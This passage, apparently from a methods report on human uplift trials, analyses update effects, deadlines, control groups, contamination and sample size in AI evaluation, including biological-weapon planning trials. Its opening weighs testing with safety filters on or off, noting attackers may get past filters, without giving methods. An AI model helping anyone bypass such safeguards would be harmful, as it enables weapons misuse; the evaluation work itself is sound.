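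A determined attacker would probably do better than participants using the model with its filters on, but worse than those using it with the filters off. The attacker might get past the filters, but would lose time and might get worse answers. Paid volunteers have much less reason to persist after a refusal, and the study's rules may forbid it. A trial with the filters on could therefore make the safeguards look stronger than they are, while a trial with them off could exaggerate the present danger. The trial with the filters off is the better guide for a developer deciding how strong the safeguards need to be, because its results don't depend on the safeguards working.

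### If the model changes during the study

Even a carefully described system may change or become unavailable before the study ends. One person Paskov and colleagues interviewed had planned an experiment around models that could run code and install software. While the team was designing it, what appeared to be the same model began refusing more requests, and the team could no longer access the earlier version. Updating the filters, system prompt or connected tools can cause such a change even if the model itself stays the same.

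The consequences of a change depend on which participants receive it. In a hypothetical example, a model's uplift is 10 points before an update and 30 points after it.

| What happens | What the study finds | What the figure means |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone with AI gets the update halfway through, and people do one short task each | 20 points | The average effect of access over that period |
| The same, but 80% of participants finish before the update | 14 points | The same kind of average, with more weight on the old version |
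| The study compares chat with an agent, and only the agent gets the update halfway through | The agent seems 10 points better | The effect of the update, if the interfaces are equally useful |

If a model update reaches everyone at once, the comparison with the control group is still sound, provided that both groups take part at the same rate over time. As Paskov and colleagues put it, the study then measures exposure to a changing system instead of the effect of one model. In the example, no version of the model had an uplift of 20 points. If the researchers know the date of the update, they can compare the treatment and control groups separately before and after it, although each comparison will have only half as many people.

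Splitting the data this way does not work when each person spends weeks on a single project. Someone who gets bad advice from the old version in the second week may spend the fourth week repairing the damage with the new version. Another may be stuck until the update and then finish quickly. The final score reflects the order in which people had the two versions, and researchers cannot separate it into an effect for each.

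An update that reaches only some of the participants with AI access is harder to handle, and it threatens internal validity. Researchers can still estimate the effect of each version if they know which accounts were updated and the developer chose those accounts at random. But a developer might update paying customers or particular countries first, which would mix up differences between the versions with differences between the people who had them.

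*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* describes two standards for trials of medical AI, SPIRIT-AI for planning them and CONSORT-AI for reporting them. SPIRIT-AI requires researchers to specify the interface and a plan for handling updates before the trial begins, and CONSORT-AI covers the system's version and update policy. However, both assume a system that mostly stays the same, and a plan is of limited use if nobody tells the researchers about an update. Developers can help by guaranteeing access to a fixed version. Without that, researchers can ask the model the same test questions every day and look for sudden changes in its answers. This could reveal a new filter or a large change in ability, but probably not a small change in how well the model explains things to a beginner.

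## How does the time allowed change the result?

The moment at which a study stops can decide whether AI appears to help. Work usually improves with time, so each group in a study has a curve of average performance against hours worked. A deadline picks one point on each curve, and the uplift is the gap between those two points:

uplift(*t*) = *s*₁(*t*) − *s*₀(*t*)

Here *s*₁(*t*) is the average score after *t* hours with the model, and *s*₀(*t*) is the average score after the same time without it.

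Suppose volunteers write a technical report, which an expert marks out of 100. Those with a model have a decent draft within two hours but then struggle to improve text they didn't write and only half understand. Their scores rise quickly, then level off at about 60. Those without a model start slowly but learn the subject as they go, and their scores keep rising towards 90.

| Hours allowed | With the model | Without it | Uplift |
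|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38 | 11 | +27 |
| 2 | 52 | 20 | +32 |
| 4 | 59 | 35 | +24 |
| 8 | 60 | 57 | +3 |
| 16 | 60 | 78 | −18 |

The curves cross just before nine hours. A researcher who gives participants a morning will report a large gain, and one who gives them two full days will report a large loss. Both results are valid, but only one may be relevant to a given decision. A gain that disappears by the ninth hour matters little if the concern is an attacker who can spend months on a plan.

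When AI works alone, its score often seems to rise fast and then flatten. In *Metrics of Agent Ability*, a note for METR (2026), Tom Cunningham plots score against expenditure, which can mean money, time or tokens. Cunningham usually draws the curve for AI agents as flattening sooner than the curve for people, and thinks this is accurate for most tasks today, though it could change. A person working with an agent may not follow either curve, because the person can step in when the agent stops making progress.

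The shape also depends on how the AI uses its extra time. METR compared models with human experts on RE-Bench, an older set of AI research tasks. According to *Can AIs do AI R&D?*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast episode with Neev Parikh of METR, the models did much better against people when they used a longer time budget for several independent attempts and kept the best one, though they still fell short of the top experts. Those models are long out of date, but a participant with an agent faces the same choice between one long attempt and several short ones.

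An evaluation with a single deadline can't show how scores change with time. METR (2026) observed that most AI research benchmarks have no human baseline, or only a human score at 8 or 40 hours. With one human score, readers can't tell whether human performance was about to overtake the AI's or had already levelled off.

Researchers can learn more about how results change over time by collecting work before the deadline. Bespoke Labs, a company that tests models working alone for 24 hours, lets each agent submit as often as it likes and returns a score after every submission. The agent never sees its score on a separate hidden test, so the company can check whether the work has improved or the agent has only tuned it to the visible score. In a study with people, it would be safer to save a copy of everyone's work each hour and mark the copies afterwards, because telling participants their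 scores would also help them. The researchers would need to name the main deadline in advance. Otherwise, they could pick whichever hour gave the most striking result.

### People who never finish

Studies summarize these curves by measuring whether participants succeed by a deadline, how long they take to reach a fixed standard, or how good their work is after a fixed time. The same participants can produce quite different results on each measure, largely because some of them don't finish.

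In a hypothetical study, two groups of ten programmers each have eight hours to repair a faulty program. Without AI, four people finish, after 4, 5, 6 and 7 hours. With AI, four people of the same ability finish an hour sooner, after 3, 4, 5 and 6 hours, and four weaker programmers also finish, after 7, 7, 8 and 8 hours.

| Measure | Without AI | With AI | What happens to people who don't finish |
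|---|---|---|---|
| Success within eight hours | 40% | 80% | They all count as failures, however close they came |
| Average time of those who finished | 5.5 hours | 6 hours | They disappear from the result |
| Average time, counting non-finishers as eight hours | 7 hours | 6.4 hours | They count as finishing at a moment when they hadn't |
| Time by which 40% had finished | 7 hours | 6 hours | They count only as slower than that |

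Among participants who finished, the average time was half an hour longer with AI, although AI slowed nobody down. AI helped weaker programmers finish, and their long times raised the average. Counting every non-finisher's time as eight hours correctly shows that AI saved time, but probably underestimates how much, because it records too short a time for six people without AI and only two with AI.

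Medical statisticians have the same problem with patients who are still alive when a trial ends. They record each one's survival time as "at least this long" and use methods that accept incomplete times. These methods work for a programmer who is still working at the eighth hour, but less well for one who gives up after two hours because the problem seems hopeless. The standard methods assume that people who leave early would have finished at the same rate as those who stayed.

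Marking the quality of work after a fixed time gives every participant a score, provided that half-finished work can earn marks, as a half-written report can. A half-repaired program may have no value, and then the measure is little different from recording whether participants succeeded by the deadline.

The time taken to reach a standard depends on where researchers set it. In the report-writing example, people with the model reach a mark of 50 after 1.8 hours, and those without it take 6.5 hours. If the pass mark is 70, people without the model reach it after 12 hours and people with the model never do. When participants decide when a job is done, the standard may differ between the two conditions. Some developers in METR's follow-up trial said that their code quality, or how many tests and how much documentation they wrote, differed depending on whether they could use AI. Part of the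 time saved could then come from participants choosing to do less work.

How researchers treat failed attempts has a large effect on METR's time horizon, one of the best-known measures in AI evaluation. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time. METR estimates each task's length by averaging the times of the people who completed it. In *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a reanalysis with published code, ErnestScribbler (2026) also accounted for the failed attempts. This raised the models' horizons by 28% to 47%, because tasks that some people had failed counted as longer. The estimated rate of improvement, measured by how quickly horizons double, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

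Human times vary so much that using the arithmetic mean instead of the geometric mean would raise the averages by about 25%, as Thomas Kwa points out in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, a note for METR (2026). If one person takes two hours and another takes eight, the arithmetic mean is five hours, while the geometric mean (the square root of 2 × 8) is four.

### METR's eight-hour pilot

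A pilot by Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud, which METR published on 30 November 2026, combined a fixed time with a fixed standard. They randomly assigned participants to use either Claude Fable 5 or Claude Opus 4.6, and gave everyone the same task of making a fine-tuning script (a program that trains an existing model further) run faster. Each participant had eight hours of active human time.

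A task like this largely avoids the problem of people who never finish, because the script works from the start and even a participant who makes no progress has a running time to record. The researchers could therefore measure how long the Fable 5 group took to match the Opus 4.6 group's performance at eight hours. It took roughly 4.4 hours, which makes people with Fable 5 about 1.8 times as fast (8 divided by 4.4).

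METR published the result as a research note, a category it describes as unpolished, less thoroughly reviewed than its main research, and not necessarily representative of the organisation's views. The study was a trial run of a method on a single task, so it is better evidence that the method is workable than that Fable 5 makes researchers 1.8 times as fast in general. The task was to make a script faster, which suits an AI agent unusually well because the agent can run the script, check how long it took and try again.

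The figure of 1.8 describes how soon one group matched the other's final result, not how much better its own final result was. In optimisation, people tend to find the big savings first. Suppose the script took 60 minutes to run and the Opus 4.6 group got it down to 30 minutes by the eighth hour. The Fable 5 group might reach 30 minutes after 4.4 hours and only 27 minutes by the end. Its members would have been 1.8 times as fast, but their script would take 10% less time to run than the other group's.

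The ratio also can't be carried over to a longer project without a further assumption. If Fable 5 speeds up every stage equally, people using it would match 40 hours of work with Opus 4.6 in about 22 hours, and the ratio would still be 1.8. If it instead suggests one idea early on that saves 3.6 hours, and the two models are equally useful after that, matching the same 40 hours would take 36.4 hours, a ratio of only 1.1. Both accounts are consistent with 4.4 hours with Fable 5 matching eight hours with Opus 4.6. Comparing the groups at several earlier levels of performance would help to show which account is right, since a constant speed-up gives the same ratio at every level.

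### Active, elapsed and computing time

The pilot's clock counted active human time, the time a person spends working on the task. When people worked without agents, this was close to elapsed time (the time from start to finish), except for breaks. With agents, elapsed time can be longer than active human time, because an agent can keep working while its user answers email or sleeps. Computing time, the total running time of all the agents, can be longer than both, because several agents can run at once.

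Suppose a programmer can do a job alone in six hours. With one agent, the programmer spends 20 minutes writing instructions, waits three hours and spends 40 minutes checking the result. With four agents working separately on the same job, the programmer spends 30 minutes writing instructions, waits the same three hours and spends an hour and a half comparing the results and choosing the best. The last column is calculated at $100 an hour for the programmer and $10 an hour for each agent.

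| | Active time | Elapsed time | Computing time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 6 hours | 6 hours | None | $600 |
| One agent | 1 hour | 4 hours | 3 hours | $130 |
| Four agents | 2 hours | 5 hours | 12 hours | $320 |

With one agent, the programmer is six times as fast in active time but only 1.5 times as fast in elapsed time. An employer who has other work for the programmer during the wait cares mostly about active time. Someone repairing a security flaw before attackers find it cares about elapsed time, and a user with little money for computing may have to care about the last two columns. Cunningham points out in a note for METR that comparing human and agent expenditure requires a common unit, such as dollars. However, a dollar figure doesn't show how long the programmer waited.

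A time limit on one of these clocks does not limit the others. Under an eight-hour limit on elapsed time, the programmer could use the single agent twice. If the limit applied to active time instead, the programmer could use it eight times, over 32 hours of elapsed time. A study that reports "eight hours" without specifying the clock could therefore mean either 8 or 32 hours of elapsed time. A faster agent would also change the result under an elapsed-time limit, even if it were no more capable.

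When jobs overlap, their elapsed times can add up to more than the time that passed. If a programmer gives two jobs to two agents at nine o'clock and finishes both at two, the jobs have taken five hours each, or ten in total, but the programmer has worked for only five. Kwa argues in a note for METR that estimating the speed-up from AI requires measuring how long people spend prompting, waiting, checking output and writing code by hand. These measurements require detailed records, such as screen recordings or code editor logs.

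Such records matter because a more capable agent may not save its user any active time. Kwa gives the example of an AI that needs half as many human interventions but fails in more complicated ways. If an older agent needs ten six-minute corrections and a newer one needs five twelve-minute corrections, the programmer spends an hour either way.

### From hours to months

According to a February progress report by METR (2026), most tasks in its original time-horizon measurements took human contractors eight hours or less, and METR needed much longer tasks to keep up with the models. Studies with human participants have the same difficulty, and their participants also change as they work.

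The most obvious reason the time allowed matters is that people need time to learn. Suppose it takes someone two hours to learn a new tool, which then makes them 1.25 times as fast. A job that would take eight hours by hand takes 8.4 hours with the tool, so in a one-day study the tool would appear to slow people down. A 160-hour project would take 130 hours, a saving of 19%. Teaching people to use the tool before timing begins removes this problem, but they still need time to learn about the task itself. AI could shorten that learning by explaining an unfamiliar program, or it could let people skip it and leave them worse prepared for later problems.

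Fatigue could raise or lower the measured uplift. An agent may take over the dull work that wears people out, but checking its output for hours takes concentration, and tired people may start to accept whatever it produces. If both groups get equally tired, the comparison is still fair, but the result applies to tired people. If one group gets more tired, some of the measured uplift comes from the length of the session. Spreading the work over several days reduces fatigue but lets people think about or discuss the problem between sessions.

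A long project also contains kinds of work that a short task leaves out. In a note on Anthropic's researchers for METR (2026), Kwa models a researcher who divides a fixed amount of time between coding and everything else. The researcher's overall uplift *U*, as a ratio, is

*U* = [*β* *g*^(*σ*−1) + (1 − *β*)]^(1/(*σ*−1))

Here *β* is the share of their time researchers spent coding before AI, and *g* is how many times faster AI makes coding. The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, describes how easily extra code can make up for a shortage of other work. When *σ* is zero, extra code can't make up for the shortage at all, as when every experiment needs a fixed amount of code and a fixed amount of thought. The formula assumes that researchers always divide their time in the best way.

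If coding took half the researcher's time and becomes 1.8 times as fast, *U* is 1.29 when *σ* is 0 and 1.40 when *σ* is 2. Both values are well below 1.8, and the choice of *σ* makes little difference. If coding becomes ten times as fast, *U* is 1.8 when *σ* is 0 and 5.5 when *σ* is 2. Kwa tests a range of values for *σ* because the right one for AI research is unknown. The more AI speeds up the work that a short study can measure, the more the result for the whole project depends on *σ*, which the study does not measure.

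Mistakes build up over a long project too. In a note on time horizons, Kwa argues that some tasks are worth handing to an AI only if it succeeds at least 98% of the time, because errors are damaging and hard to spot. In a study of one short task, a 90% success rate looks almost as good. Over 20 such tasks in a row, if each depends on the one before and nobody catches the errors, the chance of finishing without a mistake is 67% with a 98% success rate and 12% with a 90% success rate. People do catch some errors, but they may need weeks to notice one. A one-day study measures the time people save by accepting faulty work but not the time they later spend repairing it. A study lasting months would measure both, but participants would have more time to drop out and the developer would have more time to change the model.

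## What are the participants with AI compared with?

An uplift figure depends on both the model and what the control group can use. In an invented example, novices with a new model succeed at a task 50% of the time, and four researchers each run the trial with a different comparison group.

| Comparison group | Success rate | Uplift of the new model | Who needs this figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novices with no tools | 10% | +40 points | A school deciding whether to allow AI in an exam that pupils otherwise sit with nothing |
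| Novices with the internet | 25% | +25 points | A government asking what AI adds to what anyone can already look up |
| Novices with the previous model | 45% | +5 points | A developer asking whether the new model needs stronger safeguards than the one already on sale |
| Experts without AI | 60% | −10 points | Someone asking whether a novice with the model could replace an expert |

One practitioner whom Paskov and colleagues interviewed gave the example of Copilot, an AI tool that suggests code. Programmers already had automatic completion, so a study of Copilot measures what it adds to that.

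Developers who test for misuse have usually compared participants who have AI with participants who have the internet. Anthropic explains that AI's usefulness should be measured against the most easily accessible alternative. The internet was a sensible comparison when the alternative to a chatbot was a search engine. Today, someone who can't get the newest model can use a slightly older one, so the relevant figure would be 5 points.

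Comparing each model only with its predecessor can hide a large total gain. If ten releases in a row each add 5 points, the total is 50 points, but no single release looks alarming. One interviewee called this a "boiling frog" problem. A fixed reference point avoids it. Anthropic measures success in its biological evaluations against what people could achieve with the tools of 2023. The LessWrong post *We need to get serious about uplift studies* suggests measuring AI in hours of work by an unassisted engineer of 2022. According to the post, new data of this kind are hard to collect because many people now refuse to work without AI. Old records of how long people took to do tasks would help, but only if the tasks have not leaked into the models' training data.

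### What counts as "internet only"?

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of dangerous capabilities, cites a definition of human uplift studies that compares AI with "status quo tools" such as internet search. But the status quo now includes AI, since search engines put AI-written answers above their results and many of the websites they list contain AI-written text.

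Researchers can block chatbots and turn off AI answers in search results, but they can't reliably recognise pages that a model wrote. They could restrict the control group to an archive of the web from 2022, but this would also remove recent papers and videos that have nothing to do with AI. Or they could leave the internet as it is, since that is what people use.

Measured uplift depends partly on whether the control group sees AI answers in its search results. Suppose that controls succeed 25% of the time without AI answers and 35% of the time with them, while people with the model succeed 50% of the time. The uplift is 25 points when controls search without AI answers and 15 points when they search with them. The second figure is smaller because the controls also had help from AI, not because the model helped less. Researchers would describe either control group as "internet only", so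 readers need to know which search engine the controls used, whether its AI answers were on, and which sites the researchers blocked.

### The ceiling on ratios

A success rate can't exceed 100%, so if a fraction *p* of the control group succeeds, the ratio of the AI group's success rate to the control group's can't exceed 1/*p*. The highest possible ratio is 4 when 25% of controls succeed and 20 when 5% do. The same limit applies to average marks out of 100.

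In May 2025, Anthropic published a system card, a document describing how a developer tested a new model, for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. It described a trial in which groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had basic internet resources. The other groups also had one of the models, with its safeguards removed. The consultancy Deloitte marked the plans.

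| Group | Average mark | Ratio to the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Dividing the rounded marks gives 1.68 and 2.52, which is consistent with the ratios. The thresholds are more of a problem. Anthropic had decided that a ratio of 5 or more would mean significant additional risk, and that 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable. With the control group at 25%, even perfect plans from everyone with AI would have produced a ratio of only 4. No model could therefore have reached the threshold for significant risk, although the trial could still suggest that a model was safe enough.

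Anthropic gave "raw uplift ≥ 0.8" as an alternative threshold but did not define it where it reported the result. If it means a gain of 80 percentage points, it was also impossible to reach, because the control group was 75 points below the maximum. If it means an average mark of 80%, a better model could have reached it.

The thresholds probably make more sense outside the trial. Anthropic derived them from an analysis of real threats, and an amateur's real chance of success may be so small that it could easily rise fivefold. Anthropic then applied similar thresholds to scores on a written plan, where people with only the internet already got a quarter of the marks.

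Opus 4's ratio was below Anthropic's threshold of 2.8, but Anthropic considered it too close to the threshold to rule out the danger and released the model with stronger protections. The trial's small size supports that caution. If the ± figures are standard deviations, which the card doesn't specify, and each group had nine people, a 95% confidence interval for the ratio runs from roughly 1.7 to 3.6. Every participant's plan contained at least one critical failure, so a mark of 63% did not mean a workable plan. McCaslin and colleagues point out that such a trial is less valuable if outsiders can't scrutinise its methods.

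Few developers published anything comparable. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from AI, compared seven AI companies in *Human uplift trials* (July 2025). The comparison listed a trial only for Anthropic, although OpenAI had published its GPT-4 study in 2024.

### Trials in the system cards of 2026

Anthropic's cards from April, June and September 2026 describe a wider range of exercises, and several of them have no group without AI.

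The study most like a conventional trial is in Anthropic's April system card for Claude Mythos Preview. Biologists with PhD-level training had 16 hours to write a laboratory protocol for a difficult virology task. Six had only the internet, ten had the older Claude Opus 4.6, and twelve had Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview also did the task five times by itself. Graders checked each protocol for 18 critical failures, any of which would have ruined the procedure.

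People with Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 critical failures, significantly fewer than the internet-only group, and people with Opus 4.6 averaged 6.6. The model alone averaged 4.0, so the biologists do not seem to have improved on it. Anthropic said it would consider the capability notable if people with the model averaged fewer than 1.8 failures. A fixed standard like this avoids the ceiling on ratios, but it applies to the assisted score and not to the uplift, so experts might meet it without help from the model.

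The card also shows why a comparison group should come from the same study. In an earlier trial, people with Claude Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 failures, fewer than people with the newer Opus 4.6 did in this one. The gap could be due to chance, to the different participants, or to the earlier trial's schedule, which let people spread their 16 hours over four days instead of three.

For the June card, on Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic paired biologists with experts in using language models and asked each pair to design a defence against a crop disease. Three pairs included a specialist in plant disease and three included a general microbiologist. Every pair had the model. Two of the three generalist pairs beat all three specialist pairs, and Anthropic concluded that the model seemed to have cancelled out the specialists' advantage. This comparison fits the danger Anthropic was assessing, that a model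 might replace rare experts. But no pairs worked without AI, so nobody can tell how large the specialists' advantage would have been without it, and three pairs of each kind is very few.

Graders estimated that the same work would have taken 40 to 95 working days without AI. The pairs took 16 hours, or two working days, which would make them 20 to 48 times as fast. But the time without AI was not measured, and experts' forecasts were badly wrong in METR's first trial with programmers, so such an estimate needs checking against people who do the work without AI. In a separate chemical exercise, Anthropic used an internet-only control group and reported that non-experts with the model did significantly better.

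Anthropic repeated the crop exercise for its September 2026 *System Card* on Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. This time the specialists scored slightly higher than the generalists, but graders couldn't reliably tell the two groups' work apart. Seven of the nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but Anthropic doesn't describe any group that tried it that way.

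Experts who probed the same model for dangerous abilities rated its uplift on a scale from 0 to 4, where 0 means no more useful than a textbook or simple web search, 3 is like consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and 4 is like consulting a world-leading one. The scale states what the model is compared with, but each expert has to imagine the comparison, and their ratings can differ widely. Two chemists thought the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0.

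Anthropic says it may omit uplift trials for models that don't advance the frontier of AI capabilities, because the result is unlikely to change its view of the risk. This saves effort, but Anthropic must then rely on other tests to decide which models get a trial.

### When the control group uses AI anyway

Even a well-chosen comparison gives a misleading result if the control group doesn't follow its assigned condition. Suppose people average 40 points on a task without AI and 50 with it. If everyone in the AI group uses the model and 20% of the control group secretly use it too, the AI group averages 50 and the control group averages 42. The researchers observe a gap of 8 points, although using the model adds 10.

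They can recover the 10 if they know how many people in each group used AI:

effect of use = observed gap / (share using AI in the AI group − share using AI in the control group)

Random assignment changed whether 80% of people used AI. The other 20% would have used it in either group. Dividing the 8-point gap between the groups by that 80% gives 8 / (1 − 0.2) = 10 points. This estimate applies only to people who follow the rules. Those who break them might gain more or less, and the gap between the groups doesn't show which.

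The calculation also depends on several assumptions. The table shows how the answer would change if one of them were wrong and the observed gap were still 8 points.

| Assumption | If it is wrong | Effect of use |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers know how many controls used AI | The true share is 40% | 13.3 points |
| Secret users gain as much as open users | They gain half as much, perhaps because they use it in a hurry | 8.9 points |
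| Controls learn nothing from people in the AI group | Shared tips raise the control group's average by 2 points | 12.5 points |
| Being in the control group doesn't itself change performance | Disappointment lowers the control group's average by 2 points | 7.5 points |

Spillover can occur when participants with AI share tips with the control participants. It differs from contamination because the control participants never use the AI themselves. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends matching the unit of random assignment to the way people influence each other. If pupils share tips within a class, researchers should randomly assign whole classes. They can also schedule the two groups at different times.

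To handle contamination, practitioners suggested to Paskov and colleagues that researchers lend participants restricted laptops, block websites and reward compliance. They also suggested an amnesty after the study, so that participants can admit to using AI without penalty. Honest answers give researchers the share that the formula needs. Some practitioners would instead remove rule-breakers from the data, which is riskier. If struggling participants are the most likely to cheat, removing them makes the model look less useful than it is, because the control group loses weaker participants while the AI group keeps them.

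People in the AI group may also ignore the model. If only 75% of them had used it, the same 8-point gap would imply that the effect of use was 8 / (0.75 − 0.2), or about 14.5 points. The effect of access is the relevant measure for estimating how a release will affect the public, since many people with access to a model never open it, while the effect of use is more relevant to the risk from a determined attacker, who will open it.

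### Participants know which group they are in

In a drug trial, the control group can take a pill that looks like the real one. Chatbots have no equivalent placebo, because people know whether they are talking to a chatbot and would soon notice if it were deliberately useless. Researchers who compare two models, as METR did in its eight-hour pilot, can at least try to hide which model each participant is using.

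Participants who know which group they are in may change how hard they try. Those with AI might attempt a harder approach because they expect help, or relax because they expect the model to do the work. Those without it might give up early, or try extra hard to prove that they don't need it. The measured uplift includes the effects of all these reactions, which can raise or lower it.

Researchers can hide from markers which participants had AI. This prevents markers from favouring or punishing AI users, but it doesn't remove the effect of differences in effort on the work itself. Markers may also recognise the style of AI-written text, so researchers can check by asking them to guess who had AI. Objective outcomes, such as whether cells are alive, depend less on a marker's opinion. To detect differences in effort, researchers can ask participants how hard they tried. In Active Site's laboratory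 trial, the two groups reported similar effort throughout, which makes a large difference in motivation less likely there.

Paskov and colleagues describe two ways to treat participants' expectations of AI. On one view, expectations are an error, so a researcher who wants to know what the model can contribute should try to remove the effect of its reputation. This matters especially when comparing studies from different years, because people expected less of AI in 2023 than they do now. On the other view, expectations are part of real use. Someone who believes AI will help may start a project they would otherwise have thought hopeless, and the model's existence caused that attempt.

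The second view is more convincing for people who have the model than for people who don't. An attacker with AI may well be bolder because of it. But nobody outside a study is disappointed by being randomly assigned to work without AI, so any uplift that comes from the control group's disappointment is an error on either view. A trial that measures only final scores can't separate this error from the effect of greater boldness.

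### When AI changes which work people do

All these comparisons assume that both groups do the same work. Outside a study, people with AI often choose different work. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026) therefore distinguishes three measures. Uplift on old tasks is how much faster AI makes the work people did before they had it. Uplift on new tasks is how much faster it makes the work they choose once they have it. Uplift in value is how much more valuable their output becomes.

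In METR's example, a programmer works for eight hours a day. A document takes an hour to write, and so does a pull request (a proposed change to a shared program). Without AI, the programmer writes four of each a day. AI halves the time for a pull request but doesn't help with documents, and the programmer now writes four documents and eight pull requests.

The old work takes eight hours without AI and would take six with it, an uplift of 33%. The new work takes eight hours with AI and would take twelve without it, an uplift of 50%. If the value of a day's work is the square root of the product of documents and pull requests, AI raises that value from 4 to about 5.7, an uplift of 41%.

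Uplift in value falls between the other two. With AI, the programmer could have done a third more of everything in the old mix, so the mix they chose must be worth at least a third more than the old day's work. Without AI, they could have done two thirds of the new mix but preferred the old one, so the old day's work was worth at least two thirds as much as the new day's. The gain in value is therefore at most 50%. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026) sets out the mathematics for any number of tasks.

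The gap between the measures widens as AI gets better at particular tasks. If a pull request takes five hours without AI and one hour with it, the uplift is 67% on old tasks, 124% in value and 200% on new tasks. METR uses the term "Cadillac task" for work that people do only because AI has made it quick. For example, someone might have an agent spend an hour building a program that would have taken 40 hours by hand, and then hardly use the program. The uplift on that task is a factor of 40, but the gain in value is close to zero.

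The ordering depends on people knowing which tasks AI speeds up and choosing their work accordingly. People who overestimate AI, as the programmers in METR's first trial did, might shift towards tasks where it slows them down, which could reduce the value of their output. People may also use AI on unsuitable tasks for a while to learn.

METR has tried to separate speed from value by asking people about both. In its survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, the median self-reported change in the value of their work was between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the measure, though METR saw reasons to doubt that the change was so large. METR (2026) warned that extra tasks that weren't worth doing before can inflate measures of speed. Such measures can also leave out the benefit when AI lets someone take on more valuable work.

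A trial with a fixed task avoids this problem because participants can't choose what to work on, but the task is still either one they would do without AI or one they would attempt only with it. The crop exercise in Anthropic's September card was the second kind for most participants, who thought it impossible without the model. Uplift on such a task has no upper limit, even if the result is worth little. In studies of misuse, a fixed task also leaves out what people would have done instead. Someone without AI might skip the complicated plan that the researchers set and choose a simpler one with a better chance of working. The trial would then measure how much AI helps with the complicated plan, but not how much more harm that person could do.

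## How much do people differ, and how many are needed?

Two people with the same model, task and deadline can get very different scores. A study has to recruit enough people for these differences to average out, and how many it needs depends on where the differences come from. Suppose volunteers write short reports, some with a model and some without, and experts mark each report out of 100. The marks vary for at least five reasons.

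| Source of variation | Example | What reduces its effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | Some people write better than others without any help | More people, a skill test beforehand, or having each person work in both conditions |
| Gain from AI | One person gains 20 points from the model and another loses 5 | More people |
| Tasks | One topic is harder than another, or suits the model better | More tasks |
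| The model's randomness | The same prompt gets a good answer once and a poor one the next time | More tasks per person |
| Graders | One expert gives a report 60 and another gives it 70 | More graders for each report |

Researchers can measure disagreement between graders by having two graders mark the same work. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* suggests a minimum intraclass correlation of about 0.70, which means 70% of the variation in marks reflects real differences between pieces of work. At that level, a study with one piece of work per person needs about 1.4 times as many people as it would with perfect graders (1 divided by 0.70). Averaging the marks of two such graders reduces this to about 1.2 times as many.

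In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026), 527 non-experts wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) misuse, some with a model and some with only a search engine. Two technical experts and two experts in the practical side of such plots marked each plan without knowing whether its writer had used the model. If a pair differed by three or more points on an 11-point scale, another expert also marked the plan. This catches large disagreements but not errors that both experts in a pair make, because their marks then agree.

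### Two designs and their standard errors

In the report-writing study, each person could work both with and without the model, or two separate groups could each work in one condition. Let *S*² be the variance of people's skill and *G*² the variance of their gains from AI. The residual variance, *R*², covers everything that changes from task to task, including the topic, the model's randomness, the grader and the writer's good and bad days. Each person does *k* tasks in each condition they work in.

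In a within-person design with *n* people, researchers subtract each person's average without AI from their average with it. Skill cancels out, because it is part of both averages. The person's gain remains, along with the noise in two averages of *k* tasks each:

variance of the estimated uplift = (*G*² + 2*R*²/*k*) / *n*

With two groups of *n* people, skill no longer cancels, because different people produce the two averages. It adds to the variance once for each group:

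variance of the estimated uplift = (2*S*² + *G*² + 2*R*²/*k*) / *n*

The second formula assumes that skill and gain are independent. If weaker people gain more, the true variance of scores in the AI group is somewhat smaller than the formula gives.

The standard error is the square root of the variance and describes how far the estimate typically falls from the true average gain. Suppose the standard deviations are 20 points for skill, 10 for gain and 15 for the residual. With 30 people and five tasks per condition, the within-person design has a standard error of √(190/30), or about 2.5 points. A design with two separate groups of 30 has a standard error of √(990/30), or about 5.7 points, even though it includes twice as many people.

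| Tasks per person in each condition | Standard error, 30 people in both conditions | Standard error, two groups of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.3 | 6.7 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 5.7 |
| 20 | 2.0 | 5.5 |
| No limit | 1.8 | 5.5 |

Giving each person more tasks soon stops improving the estimate. With unlimited tasks, researchers would know exactly how much these 30 people gained, but another 30 people would have gained a different amount, and only adding people reduces that uncertainty. To match the within-person standard error of 2.5 points with five tasks each, the two-group study would need about 156 people per group.

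The same reasoning explains why rerunning the model doesn't help. Researchers who test a model alone can ask it the same question 50 times and average the results. In a study with people, each participant writes their own prompts, reads the replies and acts on them. Rerunning the prompts would produce other replies, but wouldn't show what the participant would have done with them. Even if the model had no randomness, people would still differ. If the model's randomness makes up 25 of the 225 points of residual variance in the example, removing all of it would cut the within-person standard error from 2.52 to 2.45, and the two-group standard error from 5.74 to 5.72.

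Researchers can also understate their uncertainty by counting tasks as if they were people. Suppose five people each do 200 tasks with AI and 200 without. Treating these as 1,000 independent pairs of scores gives a standard error of 0.7 points, but the correct figure is 4.5, because the study measures the gain for only five people. METR's first trial with programmers had 246 tasks but only 16 developers. *Effect of AI on programming productivity*, a CMU Statistics teaching exercise that uses the trial's data, therefore suggests a random-effects model, which can give each developer their own typical speed. To get the uncertainty right, the model should also let the effect of AI differ between developers.

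A study's statistical power is its chance of detecting an effect of a given size if that effect exists. For 80% power at the usual 5% significance level, the true effect has to be about 2.8 standard errors. That is an uplift of about 7 points for the within-person study and about 16 points for the two-group study. If the true uplift were 7 points, the two-group study would usually miss it. When it did find a significant gain, its estimate would be above 11 points, which is at least 60% too high.

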